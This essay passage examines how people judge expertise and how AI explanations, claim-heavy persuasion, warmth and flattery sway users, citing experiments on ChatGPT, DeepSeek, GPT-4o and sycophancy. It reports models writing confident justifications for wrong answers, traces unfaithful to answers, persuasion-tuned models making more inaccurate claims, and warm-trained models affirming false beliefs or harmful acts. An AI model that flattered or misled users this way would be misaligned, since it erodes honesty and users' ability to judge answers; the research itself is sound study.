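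These judges knew the subject, unlike Fox's audience, and they still couldn't tell the two apart. But whereas Fox was bluffing, Collins knew a great deal about gravitational-wave physics, and his answers were good evidence of that knowledge. They would have misled the judges only if the judges had inferred that he could run an experiment. The test also used a fixed set of written questions, so nobody could follow up on a weak answer or ask for a calculation.

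A patient might meet a sales representative for an implant company who has watched hundreds of knee operations and can explain each step as well as the surgeon, including what goes wrong and how surgeons fix it. His explanations could be a reasonable basis for believing him about how the operation works, but not for letting him perform it. She also can't tell from them whether he would mention a better treatment that his company doesn't sell.

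Comparing Fox with Collins gives a rough idea of how hard the cue is to fake. A friendly audience with no background in the subject accepted answers that an actor had learned for the occasion. Collins needed decades of contact with the field to give answers that satisfied specialists, and by then he had acquired much of the knowledge that the cue is supposed to indicate.

### Why listeners stop asking

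Even a patient who could expose a bluffer may not try. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency of people to think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because people had found while writing that they didn't know how the parts worked together. The illusion was stronger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts, film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits.

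One likely reason is that people mistake familiarity with the parts for knowledge of how they interact. A patient who hears that a flap of cartilage is catching in her knee can picture this happening. She may feel that she understands the operation and see no need to ask how the surgeon will decide what to cut or, perhaps most importantly, whether people without pain often have similar flaps. Rozenblit and Keil didn't study patients or advisers, so it is an inference that the illusion stops people from asking such questions. The inference is plausible because people rarely ask about what they think they already know.

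Reimer and colleagues found a related gap between how informed the Basel students felt and how much they knew. On six true-or-false items about their course regulations, students who said they knew the regulations well did not score significantly better than the rest (3.90 against 3.68, with a point off for each wrong answer). They did answer more of the items instead of choosing "I do not know".

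The students in Peer and Babad's study show that people can notice such gaps when something prompts them to look. Few patients get that prompt during an appointment, and many would find it rude to keep asking a doctor why. The bluffer in the earlier calculation would fail at least one of three questions 78% of the time. If only one listener in five asks all three, and listeners recognise a failure half the time, he is caught in about 8% of his conversations.

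## Explanations, length and number of claims in AI answers

A knee patient may notice that a surgeon is bluffing when the surgeon runs out of prepared answers. A chatbot rarely runs out, because a language model can continue whatever text it receives and doesn't need a script that grows with every round of questions, as a human bluffer does. The patient can ask it why cartilage tears, why a torn flap would make the joint lock, how an operation frees the joint and which trials support that, and get several more fluent paragraphs each time.

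Suppose a patient asks a chatbot the kind of question it answers correctly 80% of the time, and it can reply plausibly to 99% of follow-up questions whether its first answer was right or wrong. Its chance of replying plausibly to five follow-ups in a row is about 95% in either case. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and the chance that the first answer was right is still 80%. If the patient is used to questioning people, she may grow more confident with every reply, although the chatbot's ability to keep replying is not in itself evidence that its first answer was right.

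She can still benefit from asking a chatbot. She can ask as many questions as she likes, including ones that would embarrass her in a surgery, and she may learn what to ask the surgeon. A system that can discuss knees in such depth has learned from a great deal of writing about them, much as Collins learned from the talk of physicists. Depth is therefore fair evidence that the source is knowledgeable, but poor evidence that any one answer is right. To judge an answer, she has to use the content of the replies, by checking a claim elsewhere or noticing that two claims conflict.

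### Reporting how an answer was reached, or arguing for it

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what led to the answer. A supporting explanation argues that the answer is right, whatever led to it. For example, a surgeon may decide to operate because he has always operated on similar knees, and cite a clinical trial only when the patient asks why. The trial could still be good evidence, and someone with the right expertise could assess it without knowing how the surgeon decided. The patient can't assess it, so she is likely to take the explanation as a report that the surgeon decided by weighing the evidence.

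Language models will write explanations for wrong answers. To prepare materials for an experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) asked ChatGPT why a particular answer to a question was correct, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Each time it wrote a fluent paragraph, similar to what it wrote when they asked only the question.

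Many users nevertheless believe that such explanations show how the system reached its answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its responses did show this, at least to some extent. Some pointed to the step-by-step layout of the mathematics, others to the sources. Several participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". The researchers add that without access to the system's internals, nobody can reliably tell whether an explanation is faithful.

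Many chatbots generate intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that models do not always follow their traces, and that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Traces may still seem more faithful than other explanations, because the model produces them on the way to its answer. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the trace itself.

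One experiment shows that people are bad at judging whether an explanation describes how an AI actually reached its answer. DeepSeek R1 solved a set of science problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answers, then wrote explanations supporting them. Participants said that V3's explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for R1's own reasoning traces and 64% for summaries of those traces. The raw traces may have felt less clear because they were long, unedited and full of second thoughts.

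### What an explanation does to reliance

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether skin or lungs contain a higher percentage of water. They had help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, and had Theta answer four of the eight correctly. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

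| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Would ask a follow-up (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 71% / 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% / 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 34% / 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 13% / 26% |

Explanations made people agree more with right answers and, to a lesser extent, with wrong ones. When answers were given on their own, people agreed more with the wrong ones, because the questions were ones where intuition misleads. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation and no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so judging the justification did not help people tell the two apart. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised users' confidence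 without helping them spot errors.

The last column shows how many participants said they would ask Theta a follow-up question. About two-thirds or more said they would after a bare answer, but only 28% said so after an answer with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants couldn't actually question Theta, so these figures measure intentions. Still, one layer of explanation seems to satisfy most people, so they stop before asking questions that might reveal a problem.

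Whether explanations do harm on balance depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time, which the researchers acknowledge is much worse than the best systems. Participants answered 48% of questions correctly with explanations alone and 53% with sources alone. If people responded in the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, which nobody has tested, the figures would be 72% and 69%. The two would be equal for a system that was right about 75% of the time. A developer of an accurate system could therefore honestly report that explanations improve users' results, even though they also lead users to accept more of the system's remaining errors.

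### Contradictions and sources

Some explanations included facts that contradicted the answer. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the 12 for right answers did. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% of the time when it was consistent.

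These contradictions occurred naturally, so differences between the questions may account for part of that gap. More strikingly, seven in ten participants accepted an answer that simple arithmetic or a second reading would have refuted. Even a reader who caught every contradiction could still be misled, because nine of the 12 wrong explanations were consistent. Finding no contradiction therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 50% to 57%.

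Sources worked better than explanations because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and participants clicked only about a quarter of the time when links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and most of them still answered incorrectly.

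Links also raised participants' confidence in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong (from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7). This is a risk if the links are bad, because an invented reference would give the same first impression as a real one to anyone who doesn't click on it. The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite studies in which AI search tools made statements that their sources did not support, and ChatGPT invented sources.

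In a smaller experiment, *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explanations that disclose weaknesses in answers that systems compose from retrieved documents. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same query, one based on relevant documents and the other on poor documents or none, and said which they trusted more. They then judged the same pair again with explanations, which might list the supporting passages, link each statement to its source, or say which aspects of the topic the answer had left out. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

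The explanations here served a different purpose from those used with Theta, so the two results are less opposed than they look. Łajewska and Balog made sure that every explanation was truthful, and a weak answer could be explicitly labelled as having "no traceable origin". Users hardly need to evaluate an answer with that label. The study therefore shows that people use honest warnings, but even with them, participants picked the better answer in only 55% of comparisons. The study was also very small, with only 21 participants, and the six who completed every batch supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

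Judging by their comments, the workers often favoured the weaker answer because it was clearer or offered something practical to do. Specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy, whether or not the examples were accurate. On questions of opinion, some said they didn't care about sources. A chatbot can supply examples and practical steps for any answer, so these preferences give little protection against wrong answers.

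### How strong is the evidence for false trust?

Palod and colleagues tried to measure the harm directly. They used problems from an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges and recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument in school science but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether eight of DeepSeek R1's answers were right, of which four were, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw the answers in different forms. The "both sides" group read reasons why each answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

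| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Supporting explanation | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Both sides | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The paper's wording overstates how well its figures support the conclusion that traces and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest in the group with no explanation. Supporting explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 percentage points, and traces did not raise it at all. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, so participants became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

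The groups are also too small to support firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone would often produce a difference of 7 points between two groups. The rise for supporting explanations is well below 7 points, and the apparent benefit of showing both sides is only 7 points fewer wrong answers accepted. Arguments against an answer might well make users more careful, but showing this would take a much larger experiment.

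Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Yet 44% of the answers they accepted after a trace they found helpful were wrong. People evidently relied on their sense of having understood, which was a poor guide to whether R1 had solved the problem.

The explanations in these experiments misled people by accident or as part of a balanced test. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations deliberately designed to keep people trusting a wrong answer. More than 200 participants reported nearly as much trust in these as in honest explanations of right answers, especially when the misleading explanations resembled the way experts communicate. People were more vulnerable on hard tasks. Participants who repeatedly noticed misleading explanations gradually lost trust, so experience with an AI gives some of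 the protection that experience with a person does, at least when users find out about the errors.

### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

Explanations usually contain factual claims, and the number of claims may matter as much as their quality. The largest experiments on this concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models hold text conversations with 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a model argued for it, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. They then used AI systems, validated against professional fact-checkers, to count and check 466,769 claims.

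In one study, researchers gave AI models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or provide facts and evidence. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to moral values moved opinions less than those given the basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

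A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it was instructed to use information, and checkers rated 62% of them accurate. Without that instruction, it made fewer than 10, but checkers rated 78% accurate. At these rates, 25 claims would include nine or ten inaccurate ones, and 10 claims would include about two. The instruction also gives the listener more accurate claims, but the listener has to find them among several times as many inaccurate ones.

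Training for persuasion had a similar effect. The researchers trained a scoring model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind, then sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

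Inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making many claims, not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found no link between persuasion and the number of inaccurate claims after accounting for the total number of claims.

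GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than with a 200-word message. This may be because it could answer each person's questions and objections, as a human expert willing to go deeper would. But a conversation also has room for many more claims than a 200-word message, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

### AI against champion debaters

If making more claims is more persuasive, human persuaders should be at a disadvantage to AI systems, because they have to remember and type each fact. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Participants chatted by text about one of 10 British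 policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI system, and weren't told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 7.2 for the tournament winners, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary participants. AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the other groups by more. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, no estimate exceeded the AI average.

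In the second experiment, the researchers tried to narrow the gap by helping the human debaters and restricting the AI. Of the original debaters, 43 returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The researchers also held another group of AI persuaders to roughly the length and speed of human messages.

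| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

(The 6.0 in the first row compares the debaters with the AI systems in their own experiment, while the 4.6 above uses the AI average across three experiments.) Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters. The restriction, however, removed the AI's whole advantage over them. The restricted AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

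The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, about twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well the partner understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

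This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write and how fast. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims mattered, because the restriction changed length, speed and claims together. One comparison also fits poorly with the idea that making more claims is more persuasive. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the debaters. Perhaps the debaters chose their few facts well, or had some other strength that made up for the difference.

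The total number of claims seems to matter more for persuasion than their density. The unrestricted AI wrote an average of about 1,900 words per conversation, and the restricted AI about 350. Going by the averages, the unrestricted AI made roughly one claim every 50 words. The restricted AI made roughly one every 30 words but was less persuasive.

Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage either. Earlier research had linked a language model's success against human persuaders to its use of words such as "completely" and "absolutely". In these experiments, AI used fewer words of conviction than the human persuaders, but it also used fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. A 300-word reply that arrives within a second might still make people think its author knows the subject. The restriction removed any such impression along with the extra claims, so the experiment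 can't show whether the impression itself had an effect.

Participants were very poor at detecting inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but someone talking to one would have had little chance of telling which kind it was.

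### Why the number of claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim may add a little to the case, as it should if the claims are independent and the listener has some reason to believe them. Different arguments may persuade different listeners, so a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to include one that works than a persuader who makes five. Or listeners may take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong, an idea the researchers trace to a 1984 paper by Petty and Cacioppo.

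Only this last explanation involves a heuristic. In the other two, listeners respond to what the claims say, even if some of the claims are false. The finding that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones doesn't show which explanation is right, because a listener who weighs every claim carefully will still be misled by false ones that she can't check. Responding to the number of claims isn't necessarily lazy, since in Chaiken's first experiment number mattered more than likability to the students who had reason to pay attention.

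An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying how much of the list people read. If people use the number of claims as a cue, a long list should persuade even those who have only skimmed it. If the persuasion comes from one well-matched argument, a single claim chosen for each listener should persuade about as well as 37 claims. If each claim adds to the effect, repeating one fact in several forms should persuade less than giving several facts, at least for listeners who notice the repetition.

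The number of claims a source makes is a reasonable cue to its expertise when people gather facts by hand. A debater who can cite a dozen relevant statistics has probably done some research, so they are more likely to know whether the proposal is a good one. A language model can produce just as many claims for either side of a question, so the number mainly reflects how long its answer was allowed to be.

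### How long the effect lasts, and for whom

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the three experiments on political opinions, and 2,782 rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the loss seems to happen within the first few months, though the two studies used different models and issues.

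Theories of persuasion predict that opinions fade faster when people form them without much thought. If listeners had merely been counting claims, the AI's effect might therefore have faded faster than the human one. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human effect. This is slight evidence against the heuristic explanation, but both remainders are too small and uncertain for the comparison to be reliable.

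A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and detected no effect of either conversation on their donations.

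All these participants had signed up for paid studies and agreed to talk for several minutes about a topic someone else had chosen. People outside a study can close the window, and many would do so long before reading 37 claims. The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage because they were strangers to the people they were persuading and could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A family doctor messaging a patient she has treated for years might be much more persuasive than a champion debater.

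The knee patient differs from these participants in other ways too. She would start the conversation herself, care about the answer and keep asking questions, so she might read far more than 14 minutes' worth. Her chatbot would usually have no instructions to persuade her of anything. The experiments also measured changes of opinion on public policy, not decisions about whether to have an operation.

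## Reassurance from people and from AI systems

The knee patient arrived worried, and she may judge the surgeon partly by whether he eases her worry. He can give her information that bears on her fear, such as a blood test result that rules out an infection in the joint. Or he can be warm and approving, and tell her that she was right to come and should trust her instincts. Both are reassurance, meaning communication that lowers worry or doubt, and both may calm her equally well, but only the information gives her a reason to think that her knee is healthier than she feared.

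Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with her symptoms have an infection, and that the test wrongly clears 5 of them and correctly clears 810 of the other 900. (These figures are invented.) A patient with a clear result then has a 5 in 815 chance of infection, or about 0.6%, down from 10%. If the surgeon tells every patient that she will be fine, a patient who hears this still has a 10% chance of infection.

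Neither kind of reassurance is evidence of competence. A receptionist can reassure a patient by reading out a good test result, and an excellent surgeon may have to give frightening news. A patient who picks the doctor who worries her least may be picking one who avoids giving bad news.

### What warmth is evidence of

Social psychologists use "warmth" to mean the impression that someone intends to help rather than harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) apply this idea to chatbots in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions.

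Between people, it is reasonable to treat warmth as a sign of caring. Doctors who care about a patient usually show it, and pretending to care through years of appointments would take a lot of effort. Pretending for ten minutes is easy, so warmth is better evidence of caring in a family doctor than in a stranger. In either case it is weak evidence of knowledge, because a doctor can care about a patient without knowing much about the patient's condition.

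Good intentions don't guarantee honesty either. A friend who praises a bad haircut means well but doesn't say what she thinks. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships. A warm doctor may therefore be less likely than a blunt one to exploit a patient, but more likely to leave out something the patient would hate to hear.

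### What reassurance does for patients

Medical researchers distinguish cognitive reassurance (explanation and education) from affective reassurance (rapport and empathy). *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies of patients who saw family doctors or used similar services. In eight studies, patients who received more cognitive reassurance were more satisfied, felt more able to cope and had fewer concerns straight after the consultation. Their symptoms improved more in seven studies, and they used less health care in three. Affective reassurance was associated with higher satisfaction but not with better health, and in three of the higher-quality studies, patients who perceived more of it had worse symptoms later.

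These are associations, and doctors may well give the most sympathy to the patients in the most pain. Doctors can also explain more easily when they know what is wrong, and that knowledge may itself improve a patient's prospects. Pincus and colleagues therefore claim only some support for the idea that cognitive reassurance is more beneficial.

By contrast, a later study, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, found that back pain patients who perceived more generic reassurance from their doctors felt more able to cope after the consultation and reported slightly less pain three months later. They were no less disabled, however. The researchers considered whether the doctors had been more encouraging to patients who were going to recover anyway, but thought this could explain only part of the result.

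Information doesn't always reassure people either. *‘No need to worry’*, a study of family doctors, cites earlier research in which reassuring statements, such as news of a normal test result, had no effect on anxiety, lowered it briefly or raised it. A normal result doesn't explain the patient's pain. In *Doctor, please tell me it’s nothing serious*, patients who feared a serious disease said that they felt reassured when the doctor explained why the complaint was not serious and what harmless thing was causing it. Effective cognitive reassurance therefore seems to include an explanation of the complaint, beyond a statement that it isn't serious.

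In *Harnessing the Placebo Effect*, Howe, Goyer and Crum (2017) tested the effect of a healthcare provider's warmth. They pricked the skin of 164 people with histamine, which causes an itchy swelling. A provider then applied a cream with no active ingredient, telling some participants that it would reduce the reaction and others that it would increase it. She also acted either warm or distant, and either competent or unsure. According to The Psychologist, the swelling was smaller when she said the cream would help and seemed both warm and competent. The effect was intermediate when she seemed only one of the two. In an article quoted by Stanford Medicine, the researchers explained that the cream had no effect when she seemed neither.

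A warm manner can therefore affect a patient's body as well as her mood, at least for a mild allergic reaction over a few minutes. One weakness of the method is that the provider knew how she had behaved when she traced the outline of each swelling, although the assistant who measured the tracings did not. A bigger problem for anyone who uses warmth to judge whom to believe is that the provider's promise about the cream was false. Her warmth made the promise more effective, but the patients who benefited had no better reason to believe it than the others.

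True reassurance can help in the same way. In an experiment described by Stanford Medicine (2018), 76 people had the same skin prick, and after six minutes a provider assured half of them that their reaction would start to fade. That one sentence made them feel better. A doctor who withholds or mumbles good news is giving worse treatment than she could.

Howe and colleagues varied warmth and competence separately, so their results don't show that a warm doctor seems more knowledgeable. The evidence that warmth makes people seem more knowledgeable comes from outside medicine. For example, the students Chaiken studied thought the administrator was more expert when he had praised them. Praise from a chatbot has a similar effect.

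### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Early research mostly measured agreement with factual claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can flatter a user while contradicting her, for example if she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers that she did what was right for her.

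The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the action in 47% of statements describing harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature.

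The researchers summarise this as models affirming users "49% more often than humans". That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which are not all comparisons of the same kind. The Reddit figure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the writer. The human rate was therefore 0% by design, while a model choosing at random between the two allowed verdicts would have scored 50%. Without posts where the community had sided with the writer, the test can't separate flattery from poor judgement. The advice results are better evidence of flattery. All the results describe models that the researchers tested between March and August 2025.

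Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effects on users. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. One of the two also varied whether the reply had a warm, human-like style, and the other varied whether participants thought that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the flattering version, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

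| | Imagined quarrel, style varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
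| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read or talked to the less agreeable version, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one.

So flattery made the adviser seem more capable as well as better-intentioned. It can be reasonable to treat agreement as a sign of competence. Suppose a woman is 70% likely to be in the right in a quarrel with her sister. An adviser who judges such quarrels correctly 80% of the time will take her side 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), while one who guesses will take it 50% of the time. If those were the only two kinds of adviser, agreement would be slight evidence of good judgement. But a flatterer takes her side every time, so where flatterers are common, agreement is stronger evidence of flattery than of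 good judgement.

Being told that they were right influenced people whatever the tone. The warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt, their willingness to make amends, their rating of the reply's quality, their trust in the adviser's capability or their likelihood of returning. It did slightly change how flattery affected trust in the adviser's integrity.

Participants became about equally convinced that they were in the right whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply. Those who thought a person had written it trusted it more and rated it more highly, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic would predict. Flattery had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, and participants called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair" about as often as the others.

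The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that they instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have trusted the first chatbot more partly because the second was harsh. The researchers did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. The live chats also had no independent verdict on who had been at fault, so some of the flattered participants may have been in the right.

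Return use here means that people said, after one conversation, that they intended to use the system again. Cheng told Stanford News (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. This is possible, but finding out would take a study of months of use.

### Models trained to be warmer

Even if tone alone hardly affects users' judgement, Ibrahim and colleagues found a different problem with friendly chatbots in a study first released in 2025. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping the same meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on factual questions.

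The warm models made more errors on every test. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since these averages are smaller. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
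|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

In the researchers' example, a user says that he is feeling down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

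Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the extra errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did on mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Three models that the researchers trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals or better. Merely instructing a model to be warm also caused errors, though fewer and less consistently.

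The training data are the study's weakest point. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning of each reply it rewrote, but they checked only 50 rewritten messages against the originals. If the rewriting softened some corrections, the models may have learned to avoid correcting people as well as to sound kind. The researchers suggest that human writing may contain the same pattern, because people often avoid contradicting others when they are being warm. They also acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that real messages may rarely combine a factual question with a confession of sadness.

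These accuracy tests involved no users, but they help to explain why Cheng and colleagues' result about tone is less comforting than it looks. Cheng and colleagues changed a reply's tone but not its content. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the content also shifted towards the kind of agreement that does sway people. Users who take a chatbot's warmth as a sign that its answer is correct would be misled by these models, because the warmer ones were less accurate.

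### Warmth without agreement

It may be possible to make a model warm without making it less accurate. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into producing harmful material. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang then changed the training data so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies, which reduced the problem in experiments on four models. They studied safety rather than factual accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether the same method would prevent errors. But their results suggest that the harm depends partly on the training examples, and that a model can learn to be kind to someone without giving in to them. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose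 training on the replies of skilled therapists, who often have to disagree with people gently.

Good doctors routinely acknowledge patients' feelings while telling them things they don't want to hear. A rheumatologist can tell a patient that she sees how much the knee hurts and knows the patient was hoping for an operation, and then explain why it would not help. *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations* notes that consultations rarely contain only one kind of reassurance, and links a style that lets patients express their feelings to better adherence to treatment and less distress. A patient who feels comfortable may also mention that she stopped taking her tablets, which the doctor needs to know.

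Approval can be accurate too. If a patient believes she ruined her knee by running, and the evidence suggests she didn't, telling her this is both kind and informative. Someone who has left a violent partner and wonders whether she overreacted needs an adviser who will take her side. A chatbot that learned to withhold approval from everyone would serve these people badly, and its disapproval would be no more informative than a flatterer's praise.

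### The case of Allan Brooks

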